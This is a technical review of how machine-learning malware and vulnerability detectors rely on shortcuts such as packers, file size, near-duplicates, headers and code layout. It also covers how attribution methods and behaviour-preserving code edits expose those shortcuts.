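A static detector cannot read most of a packed Windows program, yet many published detectors do well on packed malware. They may be detecting the packing itself, a possibility that Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues tested in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020). In data from a security company, they found packing in 75% of malicious files and in up to 50% of harmless ones, so a detector that treated all packed files as malicious would raise many false alarms.

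Their collection held 50,724 programs found in use: 33,681 packed malicious ones, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones. They also packed all these programs with nine commercial or free packers, so they could control which packer was applied to each class. The results below are for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, trained on 56,543 static features. Support vector machines and neural networks gave similar results.

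When the training data contained packed malware but only unpacked harmless programs, the classifier flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. In a second test, the researchers packed the files themselves. A classifier trained on this packed malware and on unpacked harmless programs flagged 99.8% of packed harmless programs. The rate was probably higher because the researchers used the same nine packers for malware and harmless programs, while the packed files in the first test were found in use and the two groups often came from different packers.

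Packers are very easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which of the nine packers had produced a file achieved 99.99% precision and recall. Aghakhani and colleagues then trained malware detectors on harmless programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five, and tested them with the two groups of packers swapped. Across all ways of dividing the nine, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%. This is far below chance, as with the reversed dates, because the classifiers had learned to recognize packers instead of malware.

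### What remains when both classes are packed

Adding packed harmless programs to the training data reduced the bias. In the experiment with files the team packed itself, the false-positive rate on packed programs fell from 99.8% to 16.0% once every harmless training program was packed too. The classifier then missed 11.2% of the malware. On the programs found in use, however, the false-positive rate for unpacked files rose from 3.2% to 16.2% as unpacked examples disappeared from the training data.

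Packing does not remove everything that separates malware from benign files. When a single packer had produced every file, classifiers could still tell the two apart. Their false-positive rates were 3.5% to 9.9%, and they missed 2.7% to 8.9% of malware. The packers had left parts of the original file intact. Themida, for example, keeps the "Rich" header left by the build tools, and this header alone gave 89% accuracy on files packed with Themida. UPX keeps one imported function from each library that the program uses, and imports alone gave 89% accuracy on files packed with UPX.

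These remnants predict the label, but few of them describe what a program does. Across packers, the most important features were byte sequences from the headers of CAB files, a Microsoft archive format. They occurred in 28,765 harmless and 2,428 malicious packed files. Another influential feature, the declared size of a program's initialised data, was larger in malware for five of the packers and smaller for three. A rule learned from one packer could therefore predict the wrong label for programs packed with another.

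Aghakhani and colleagues tested the classifier on unfamiliar packers by leaving one packer at a time out of the training data. The false-positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six packers, but 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. The classifier had relied on version information that most packers preserve and kkrunchy strips out. When the team trained the classifier on all nine packers and tested it on packed programs found in use, it missed about 42% of the malware.

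Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, found the same weakness in a neural network that processes programs as images. The network performed well only on packers that were in its training data. Adding packed harmless programs to that data improved its results at first but then made them unstable. Another 2026 study also varied the share of packed files, then extracted decision trees from the detectors.

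In the cleanest test, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program and attaches it to a file that is otherwise the same for every program. A static detector can then learn nothing about behaviour and should be right half the time, but it was right 72.7% of the time. Harmless programs in the collection were larger on average, and encryption preserves size, which also affects the file's measured randomness (entropy). Without size and entropy, accuracy fell to 56.9%. It was still above 50% because the team had chosen the other features using a collection with more malware than harmless programs. When they chose those features again using a balanced set, accuracy was 50%. The experiment could identify the features responsible because encryption had removed almost all the others.

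File size is not a shortcut in every collection. *Bytes to Threats* plots the sizes of 201,549 Windows programs from another dataset, and the curves for malicious and harmless files largely overlap.

### Commercial detectors

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs from each packer to VirusTotal. They looked at the results from six products whose makers described them as using machine learning on static features. The products flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed harmless programs. For every product and packer, including the team's own encrypting packer, the rate for packed malware was within two percentage points of the rate for packed harmless programs, so the verdicts on these files were almost no help in telling malicious programs from harmless ones.

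This is not a controlled experiment, because nobody outside the companies knows what data they trained on, and the products have changed since 2019. The finding still matters for research datasets that take their labels from antivirus products. When the team packed 613 ordinary Windows 10 system programs with Themida, 564 of them were each flagged by more than ten products. A dataset that counts a file as malicious once five products flag it, roughly the rule in EMBER2024, would probably have mislabelled most of these programs. A detector trained on those labels would learn the products' bias against packing.

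### Malware drawn as images

Some researchers turn programs into pictures and train an image classifier on them. In the simplest version, called a byteplot, each byte becomes a grey pixel and the row width is fixed in advance. The classifier usually sorts malware into families, which are groups of programs that share a code base, and published accuracies are often 97% to 99%.

*Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, compared four ways of drawing the same programs, as grey byteplots, colour byteplots, plots of how often one byte follows another, and plots of local entropy. The 10,010 unpacked programs were divided into 14 classes of equal size, two of them harmless. Networks reached 100% accuracy on these programs with all four encodings, but so did a random forest given only the file size. Every unpacked program also had a near-duplicate in another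 part of the data, so a network could succeed by memorizing its training files.

Cardeira repeated the comparison on smaller sets of programs processed with six tools for packing or disguising code. File size alone still gave at least 94% accuracy for five of the six tools, but the networks did not necessarily use it. On programs compressed with ZIP, size alone gave 94%, while the best network reading anything other than entropy plots reached only 56%. Those networks evidently made little use of size, perhaps because Cardeira resized all images to the same dimensions.

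Programs packed with MPRESS are the exception, as they had no near-duplicates and size alone gave only 52.5%, but the grey byteplots reached 96.5% and the entropy plots 99.6%. Cardeira takes this as evidence that the networks learned something real about the families. The result counts against near-duplicates and size as explanations, but the networks could have used other shortcuts. The programs were synthetic, and Cardeira did not know how their makers had produced the packed versions, so the process may have left artifacts. The MPRESS set also had only 520 files.

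In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) studied near-duplicates in ten public datasets. Dataset builders usually remove duplicates by comparing a digest of each file, but two files with different digests can produce the same image. For example, two Android apps might contain identical code and differ only in their signatures. In one dataset whose builders had removed duplicate files, 14.9% of test images were still identical to a training image. In another dataset, MaleVis, half the test images had an exact or near copy in the training set.

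When Larson and Leach removed the near-duplicates and retrained, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven datasets and did not fall significantly on the other two. On MaleVis it fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself, so the researchers kept the clean test images and put the extra copies of other images back into training. Accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the lower figure, so the earlier advantage had come from test images with a copy in the training set. Recognising known programs is useful in an antivirus product, but it doesn't show how well a network will classify new ones.

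Larson and Leach also changed only the width of the rows in the images, leaving the programs and labels identical. When networks were trained at one width and tested at another, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 76.3% on a dataset of memory images, and from 63.8% to 30.7% on MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware. This loss must come from how the bytes were laid out, whereas a change of app store or year alters many features together. Training on several widths at once removed the loss, and accuracy was at least 98.2% on the memory images and 64.9% on MOTIF at every width.

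## Attribution studies of which bytes a malware detector reads

Retraining a detector on different files can show that it depends on their source, age or packer, but seldom shows which part of a file is responsible. Researchers use attribution methods to look for that part in a trained network. These methods score each byte of a file by its contribution to the network's output. Researchers can then add up the scores by region to estimate how much the verdict depends on the code, the headers or the empty space between sections.

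### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a network's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. As a measure of importance, it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns x no importance, although x caused the whole rise.

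Their alternative, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path:

1. Choose a baseline, an input that carries no signal, such as a black image or an empty file.
2. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and mark evenly spaced points on it.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the output for every feature.
4. For each feature, average these gradients and multiply the result by the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline.

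With more and more points, the average becomes an integral. For a network F, an input x and a baseline b, the attribution of feature i is

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(b), so a researcher can check whether the number of points was large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value.

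Suppose a model multiplies two features, F = x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which equals α, the fraction of the distance travelled along the straight line from baseline to input. With four points, the gradients are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The same holds for x₂, so the attributions add up to 1.25 instead of 1, which shows that four points are too few. With 50 points, each feature gets 0.51, close to the exact answer of 0.5.

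A model that averages the two features, F = (x₁ + x₂)/2, also gives each feature an attribution of 0.5, because both gradients are 0.5 everywhere. But the two models follow different rules. If one feature dropped to zero, the first model's output would fall to 0 and the second's only to 0.5. The attributions show that both features mattered, but not how the model combined them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover interactions between features or the logic of the network.

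Other methods can divide the credit differently from integrated gradients. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line between baseline and input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time and averaging each feature's effect over all possible orders. This gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

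Bytes pose a further problem because they are codes, and nothing meaningful lies halfway between two of them. Researchers therefore interpolate between the vectors that represent the bytes inside the network, although most points along that line correspond to no real file.

### MalConv

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a network that reads a Windows program as a sequence of up to about two million bytes. It turns the bytes into vectors and applies 128 filters to successive blocks of 500 bytes. Each filter responds to a learned pattern, and the network keeps only that filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs. The network computes the probability of malware from these 128 numbers, so at most 128 blocks, or 64,000 bytes, can determine the result.

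In earlier work, models trained on harmless files from a clean Windows installation had learned to recognise files from Microsoft rather than benign files in general. To avoid this shortcut, the team trained MalConv on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, half of them malicious. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 89.6% on other files from the company and 88.1% on a public collection.

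Only the winning blocks affect MalConv's output, so Raff and colleagues could list them. In 224 files from the public collection, 58% to 61% of these blocks lay in the PE header and only 13% to 15% in the main code sections. This was some improvement on earlier models based on short byte sequences, which had taken almost all their information from the header. Blocks from a section created by the packer UPX counted towards "malicious" 697 times and towards "benign" 596 times. Raff and colleagues suggest that MalConv may have avoided equating packing with malware, but these counts are weak evidence for this because they ignore how much each block contributed.

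Raw-byte detectors have since moved towards transformers, the type of network behind language models, as *Bytes to Threats* describes. The two attribution studies below examine the older convolutional detectors.

### What shallow and deep layers respond to

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, examined a network that reads the first 100 KB of a file and has five convolutional layers, compared with one in MalConv. They trained three versions on up to 15.6 million files and looked at what each stage responded to.

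The network first converts each byte to a vector, placing bytes that it can use interchangeably close together. The bytes placed far from the others included the codes for the letters "e", "o" and "t" and for the machine instruction that calls a function. The filters in the first convolutional layer, which cover 11 bytes each, responded mainly to pieces of text, such as the names of Windows functions, and to short runs of instructions. In one version of the network, the most heavily used filter responded only to padding between sections.

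Coull and Gardner combined integrated gradients with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to see what influenced the final classification of six files from three ransomware families. The instruction patterns were no longer among the important features. The signs of malware were instead a checksum of zero, a missing signing certificate, a data section over ten times larger in memory than on disk, and certain imported functions. They note that a zero checksum is not malicious in itself, but that many malicious files have incorrect checksums.

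In several of the files, the strongest sign of a harmless program was the "Rich" header. Its contents are encrypted and look random, so the network could hardly have learned anything from them. Coull and Gardner believe the network instead learned to detect whether the header is present. Only Microsoft's linker, the tool that assembles compiled code into a program, adds this header, and much malware is built with other tools.

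A malware detector that relies on which linker made a file is probably using a shortcut. The choice of linker has no bearing on what a program does, and its correlation with the label would weaken if malware authors changed their tools. This reliance has been presented as a success because human analysts also look at the linker.

More data and stronger regularization (measures against memorizing the training files) did not remove such features. The most regularized version treated a non-zero checksum as a sign of a harmless file, while the other two versions treated a zero checksum as a sign of malware. It also had the lowest F1, 0.869, compared with 0.943 for the version trained on the fewest files.

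Demetrio and colleagues had earlier analysed MalConv and found nearly all the most influential bytes in the headers, with little connection to anything an analyst would recognise. Coull and Gardner credit their better result to a deeper network and more training data. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't separate their effects, and the evidence on final verdicts comes from only six files.

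### How much weight falls on empty space

Perasso and colleagues measured how attribution divides among regions of a file, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless Windows programs. The malicious programs were 30 from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers, and the harmless ones came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The study examined two networks trained on EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. One was a version of MalConv that read the first 1 MB of each file, and the other was BBDNN, which has Coull and Gardner's design and read the first 100 KB.

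The baseline was an empty file consisting only of padding symbols, and the team computed gradients at 50 points. For each program, they squared the attributions, added up the squares in each region and divided by the total for the whole file. Since malware often renames or removes the ".text" section, they counted the first executable section as code. These are the average shares:

| Network and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Overlay |
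|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 0% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 0% |

Code received the largest share in every row, which is better than expected from the earlier findings about headers. The remaining 9% to 33% went to parts that the team did not measure separately, including the PE header. The result doesn't directly contradict the findings of Raff and colleagues, who counted blocks instead of adding up scores and had trained MalConv on different data.

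Perasso and colleagues also computed an aggregate score by subtracting the shares for the three regions that should be irrelevant from the share for code. A positive score means that code received more attribution than the three regions combined. The score was 0.294 for MalConv and 0.250 for BBDNN, but these are averages, and the score differs widely between malicious and harmless files. For BBDNN, the shares in the table give a score of 0.41 on malicious files and only 0.05 on harmless ones, where slack bytes received almost as much attribution as code.

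In both networks, slack bytes weighed about three to four times as much in harmless files as in malicious ones. An unused gap between sections is no evidence that a program is safe, so this looks like a shortcut. However, all the harmless files came from Microsoft, the kind of source that had misled Raff and colleagues' earlier models, so this weight may reflect how Microsoft builds its system files and may not hold for other harmless software.

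The size of a region also affects its share. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that longer sections contribute more to the total, so code may lead partly because there is more of it. However, the DOS header received 2% to 7% of the attribution, although it usually takes up no more than a few hundred bytes, even with the small program that follows it. Squaring the scores favours a few high scores over many low ones. One byte with a score of 10 adds 100 to its region, while ten bytes with a score of 1 add only 10. Squaring also removes the sign, so the shares do not show whether bytes pushed the verdict towards "malicious" or "harmless".

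The zero for the overlay is probably weak evidence of how the networks would treat appended data. The overlay comes at the end of a file, and most of the 420 files were longer than 1 MB, so the networks would usually not have received those bytes. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) found that a different kind of classifier did use signature data from the overlay.

Empty space can also help a network that reads programs as images. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), heatmaps for several malware families highlighted the PE header. For the Debris family, they highlighted an area just after the header that is empty in a way peculiar to that family.

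### Choosing among explanation methods

An analyst who relies on such shares needs to know whether the attribution method describes the network correctly. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy:** the network's confidence in its answer falls quickly when someone removes the features with the highest scores.
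- **Sparsity:** only a few features receive high scores, so a person can review them.
- **Completeness:** the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input.
- **Stability:** repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
- **Efficiency:** an explanation arrives fast enough not to hold up the analyst.
- **Robustness:** an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict by manipulating the input.

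They tested six methods on four detectors: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker. Three methods use the network's internal weights. These are plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Arp and colleagues also used in their audit of VulDeePecker's data. The other three, LIME, LEMNA and SHAP, only query the network with randomly altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to its answers. The averages over the four detectors were:

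| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is perfect) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

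Of the six methods, integrated gradients and LRP did best overall. The three that rely on altered copies of an input often ranked different features highest when run on it twice. They also failed completely on many harmless Android apps because no random change made the network classify the app as malicious, which left nothing to compare. None of the six methods was robust against deliberate manipulation.

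The first three methods have perfect stability scores because they involve no randomness, so they give the same result each time, whether or not it is right. Descriptive accuracy is more informative, but Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out that removing features can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) raises a similar objection to a common form of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values from other files. A single compiler or packer shapes many features of a Windows program at once, so the resulting mixture may match no real program.

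Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst would, and report features unrelated to security in all four datasets. The PDF detector, for example, gave weight to the number of page boxes in US letter size. Other features made sense, such as the instructions that the GoldDream malware family uses to intercept text messages and calls, which one Android detector highlighted.

Warnecke and colleagues found the page-box shortcut without being told to look for it, which suggests that attribution can reveal unexpected shortcuts. The PDF detector's readable feature names helped. With raw bytes, an analyst first has to work out what the highlighted positions contain. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that even named features may be only distantly related to a program's behaviour. On Windows programs, attributions typically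 point to header fields, section properties or imported functions.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Warnecke and colleagues judged by eye which features were artifacts. A stricter test needs a model known to use a particular shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built such models for images rather than programs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

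They then added the planted signal to images that a model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class. They used four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to produce heatmaps for both kinds of model. They compared the heatmaps using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar.

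When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, the heatmap from integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.19. False alarms were also common. When the model did not use the tag, the heatmap still had a similarity of 0.46 to the ideal map for a model that did.

Detection is harder when an analyst does not know about the signal and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing heatmaps from spurious and normal models, reasoning that an analyst would get no warning if the maps were very similar. For integrated gradients and the tag, the similarity was 0.35. They conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown signal, but 0.35 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. An analyst might still be unable to use the difference,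 because two normal models may also produce different maps and an analyst normally has only one model to inspect.

The team therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among participants who did not know that the model might rely on a spurious signal, the median rating for models that did rely on one was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations thus made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who did know, the median was below 3 only in the group whose explanations measured how much the model relied on concepts chosen in advance, such as the stripes. The median stayed at 3 for those shown heatmaps, which in this part came from SmoothGrad, a method related to integrated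 gradients.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations do contain the missing information. They first showed that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. On the test for unknown signals, heatmaps designed to be ideal scored 0.991, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996.

Their own test, also on images, replaces the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy with integrated gradients on two datasets. "Unrelated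 images" are those that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The results on unrelated images are surprising, because those heatmaps show nothing that a person would recognise as a sign of the shortcut. But the shortcut was not entirely unknown, since the second classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same planted signal, and whoever built them had to know it. Cardozo and colleagues therefore show that a heatmap can carry traces of a shortcut, but not that an analyst with one suspicious model could find them. Their result is consistent with the failure of the participants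 in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

Neither team tested programs, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond images. A Windows file has an advantage over a photograph because software can divide it into regions with known functions. Perasso and colleagues used this, but their method measures only regions that someone has already listed as suspicious, and they expect the networks learned other spurious correlations elsewhere.

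The "Rich" header comes closer to being a shortcut discovered through attribution, because Coull and Gardner had not suspected that region beforehand. They drew on their knowledge of build tools to suggest a reason. Packing experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues make it more plausible that a network would use this header, since the header alone was enough to classify most files from one packer. But Coull and Gardner did not compare malicious and harmless files built with the same linker, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

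## Edits to source code that leave its behaviour unchanged

Attribution scores indicate which parts of an input influenced a network's output, but not what the output would have been without them. With source code, researchers can find out by editing a program and running the network on it again. Since only the edit differs between the two runs, it must have caused any change in the output.

### Two edits and their expected verdicts

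This C function adds up an array of four numbers, but its loop runs five times and reads past the end of the array:

```c
int add_up(void) {
    int a[4] = {1, 2, 3, 4};
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

Suppose a detector classifies the function as vulnerable. Renaming `total` to `result` is a behaviour-preserving edit. The loop still reads past the end, so the prediction should stay the same. If it changes, the detector was relying on the name. Replacing `<=` with `<` stops the loop after four iterations and removes the flaw, so the prediction should change to "safe". If it doesn't, the detector was relying on something other than the flaw.

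Neither test is enough by itself, because a detector that labels every function vulnerable always passes the renaming test, and one that changes its label after any edit always passes the repair test.

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, used both kinds of edit to test five detectors they had trained on SARD, the collection of test programs that also supplied part of VulDeePecker's data. Comments in SARD mark each flaw and its repair, which helped the team write rules for recognising ten types of flaw. For example, where a program copied too much data into a buffer, a flaw-keeping edit made the buffer slightly smaller or the copy slightly longer, and a flaw-removing edit made the two sizes equal.

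About 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed a detector's verdict, but after about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw, the detector still classified the code as vulnerable. The table shows each detector's results averaged across flaw types. An ideal detector would score 100% in both columns.

| Detector | Input | Flaw kept, verdict unchanged | Flaw removed, verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
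| DeepWukong | graph | 98.6% | 28.1% |
| ReVeal | graph | 98.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepDFA | graph | 97.6% | 11.4% |
| LineVul | tokens | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | tokens | 93.8% | 30.3% |

LineVul never changed its verdict after either kind of edit, so its perfect score on edited programs that kept their flaw is not evidence that it recognised the flaw. Without LineVul, the 84% would be 80%. SySeVR has the best score for repaired programs, partly because it changes its verdict more readily after any edit. It reversed its verdict on 92% of programs in which a double free (releasing the same memory twice) had been repaired, but also on 36% of the edited programs that still had this flaw.

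These results are strong evidence that the detectors were not checking for the flaw itself, but weaker evidence that they used spurious features. Many of the repairs change only a number, and a detector that replaces numbers with generic tokens, as VulDeePecker does, could not distinguish the two versions. It might still be using a core feature that the repair leaves in place, such as a call to a risky copying function. To show that a detector uses a spurious feature, researchers have to change that feature and leave the flaw unchanged.

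### Layout, names and code that never runs

In *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues treat coding style, control flow and naming as confounders. All three vary between software projects, so they can predict the label if some projects supply more of the vulnerable functions than others. The team trained several models on BigVul: two transformers (CodeT5+ and LineVul), a graph network (ReVeal) and a recurrent network based on VulDeePecker (StackLSTM). They tested each model on the original test functions and on edited versions of them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable functions and the share of safe functions that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

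| Test functions | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal | StackLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Reformatted in one of four common styles | 59.0–59.2% | 57.7–59.0% | 63.4–63.6% | 62.8% |
| Reformatted, variables renamed, comments removed | 50.7% | 50.4% | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Obfuscated, with needless statements added | 53.6% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 50.7% |

Reformatting changes only spaces and line breaks, yet it removed the transformers' entire lead of about 30 percentage points. Layout must therefore have been one of their main cues. One flawed function from the PHP language shows how the original score was misleading. LineVul correctly called it vulnerable, but gave the most weight to a line that fills a matrix with zeros, while the flaw was in code that converts a value without checking its type. The highlighted tokens, `float` and pairs of curly brackets, occurred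 together in 198 vulnerable training functions and only 67 safe ones. After a small style change that left the flaw in place, LineVul called the function safe.

Imgrund and colleagues summarised the overall effect by combining each model's answers on all versions of a function, giving more weight to versions that a language model rated as more natural. LineVul's balanced accuracy was then 58.7%, which is 37% below its original score, while ReVeal's was 1% above its original score. The team concluded that the predictions of ReVeal and StackLSTM rest on causal features, but this doesn't follow from these results. Graphs and token sequences preserve little of a program's layout, so these models could hardly have reacted to reformatting, and obfuscation reduced both to guessing.

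The effect of renaming is harder to interpret than that of reformatting. Programmers usually choose names for a reason, and a reader can infer something about what the code should check from a variable called `length`. A renamed function behaves the same but contains less information, so accuracy may drop because the classifier has lost useful evidence as well as a shortcut. Removing comments can also remove useful evidence, and comments can affect language models that judge code from a prompt.

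Which of these features a network uses depends on its training data. LineVul relied heavily on layout when trained on BigVul. Das and colleagues trained it on SARD instead, and changing the indentation of the test programs then lowered its precision and recall by less than half a percent. Renaming identifiers lowered its precision by 68%. SySeVR, which replaces names with generic symbols before training, lost 7% of its precision and 10% of its recall.

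Replacing names with symbols hides them from a graph network too, but graphs have other spurious features. Das and colleagues added either an empty print statement or a branch that can never run, neither of which affects the flaw. The branch lowered recall by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal. The print statement lowered it by 18% for ReVeal and less than 1% for DeepWukong, which uses only control and data dependences. DeepDFA uses only data flow, and neither edit measurably affected it.

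A likely cause is that some repairs in SARD add a condition that is never true, which Das and colleagues found in 326 source files. A network trained on these files could learn that impossible conditions mean "fixed", and then miss real flaws in programs that contain such conditions. This may not be the whole explanation, since the team saw a similar effect for ReVeal with functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, the two projects in Devign.

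Random edits can fail to reveal a shortcut. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on BigVul. Its F1 was 0.36 on the original test functions and 0.32 after random renaming, but 0.21 when the new names were typical of the opposite class in the training data. On Devign, random renaming had no effect on F1, while names from the opposite class lowered it from 0.61 to 0.52. A name that the model has not learned to associate with either class is unlikely to change its prediction, so a detector that withstands random renaming may still rely on particular names.

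### Shrinking a program while the verdict holds

A researcher who tests names or layout has to suspect them first. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, avoided this by deleting as much of a program as possible without losing the "vulnerable" verdict, then checking whether the flaw was still there. They adapted delta debugging, a method that programmers use to reduce a crash report to the few lines that cause the crash:

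1. Take a flawed function that the model correctly calls vulnerable, and split it into pieces.
2. Delete some of the pieces. Keep the shorter version if it compiles, the model still calls it vulnerable, and the deletion has not created a new flaw.
3. Repeat with smaller pieces until no single token can go without breaking one of these conditions.
4. Use Infer, a conventional program analyser, to check whether the original flaw remains.

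In one example, a function copied 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The shortest version of the function still had both buffers and a loop, but the loop was empty, so nothing was copied. The model, a convolutional network with an F1 score of 97%, still classified it as vulnerable.

Suneja and colleagues turned this check into a measure called signal-aware recall. Unlike ordinary recall, it counts a detection only if the flaw is still present in the shortened function:

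signal-aware recall = detected functions whose shortened version keeps the flaw / all flawed functions

If a model detects 95 of 100 flawed functions and the flaw survives in 58 of the shortened versions, its recall is 95% and its signal-aware recall is 58%. The two measures are equal if every detection depends on the flaw.

The team tested a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network on three datasets. s-bAbI, which contains only buffer overflows, and Juliet, which covers many types of flaw, are synthetic. The third contains 6,728 functions from real projects on GitHub. The ranges cover the three networks.

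| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% |
| Juliet | 98.6–99.9% | 76.0–77.0% |
| GitHub | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% |

The large drops are on synthetic code. On the GitHub functions, the flaw remained in about 85% of detected cases, but these models were only 57% to 60% accurate, which made them barely useful.

Some of the scores are too high. On Juliet, the team could not shorten 14% of the convolutional network's detections, mostly because the functions needed Windows files missing from the team's Linux system. An unshortened function still contains its flaw, so it counts in the model's favour. If none of them counted, the network's signal-aware recall on Juliet would be about 63% instead of 77%.

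However, a low score has more than one possible explanation. A detector might classify a function as vulnerable when it lacks signs of safety, such as a length check. Deleting the flaw would not change that detector's prediction, even though a missing check is relevant to the task. The shortened programs are also fragments unlike the functions in the training data, so a model's predictions on them may be weak evidence of how it classifies normal code.

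On the synthetic datasets, the three networks agreed on more than 90% of the functions whose flaw survived. Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that very different networks had learned the same quirks of the data. But the agreement could also come from the programs themselves, if some functions won't compile without the flaw.

### A flawed function and its patch

Real patches provide ready-made flaw-removing edits. The paired tests described earlier use them to examine finished models. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, also used them to study what language models learn from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. They use the term "Semantic Trap" for a model that recognises code resembling vulnerable code without recognising the vulnerability. Such a model should show three symptoms:

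- It does well when the safe examples are unrelated functions, and badly when they are patched versions of the flawed ones.
- It does worse when the patch makes a smaller change to the text.
- Its score falls after behaviour-preserving edits.

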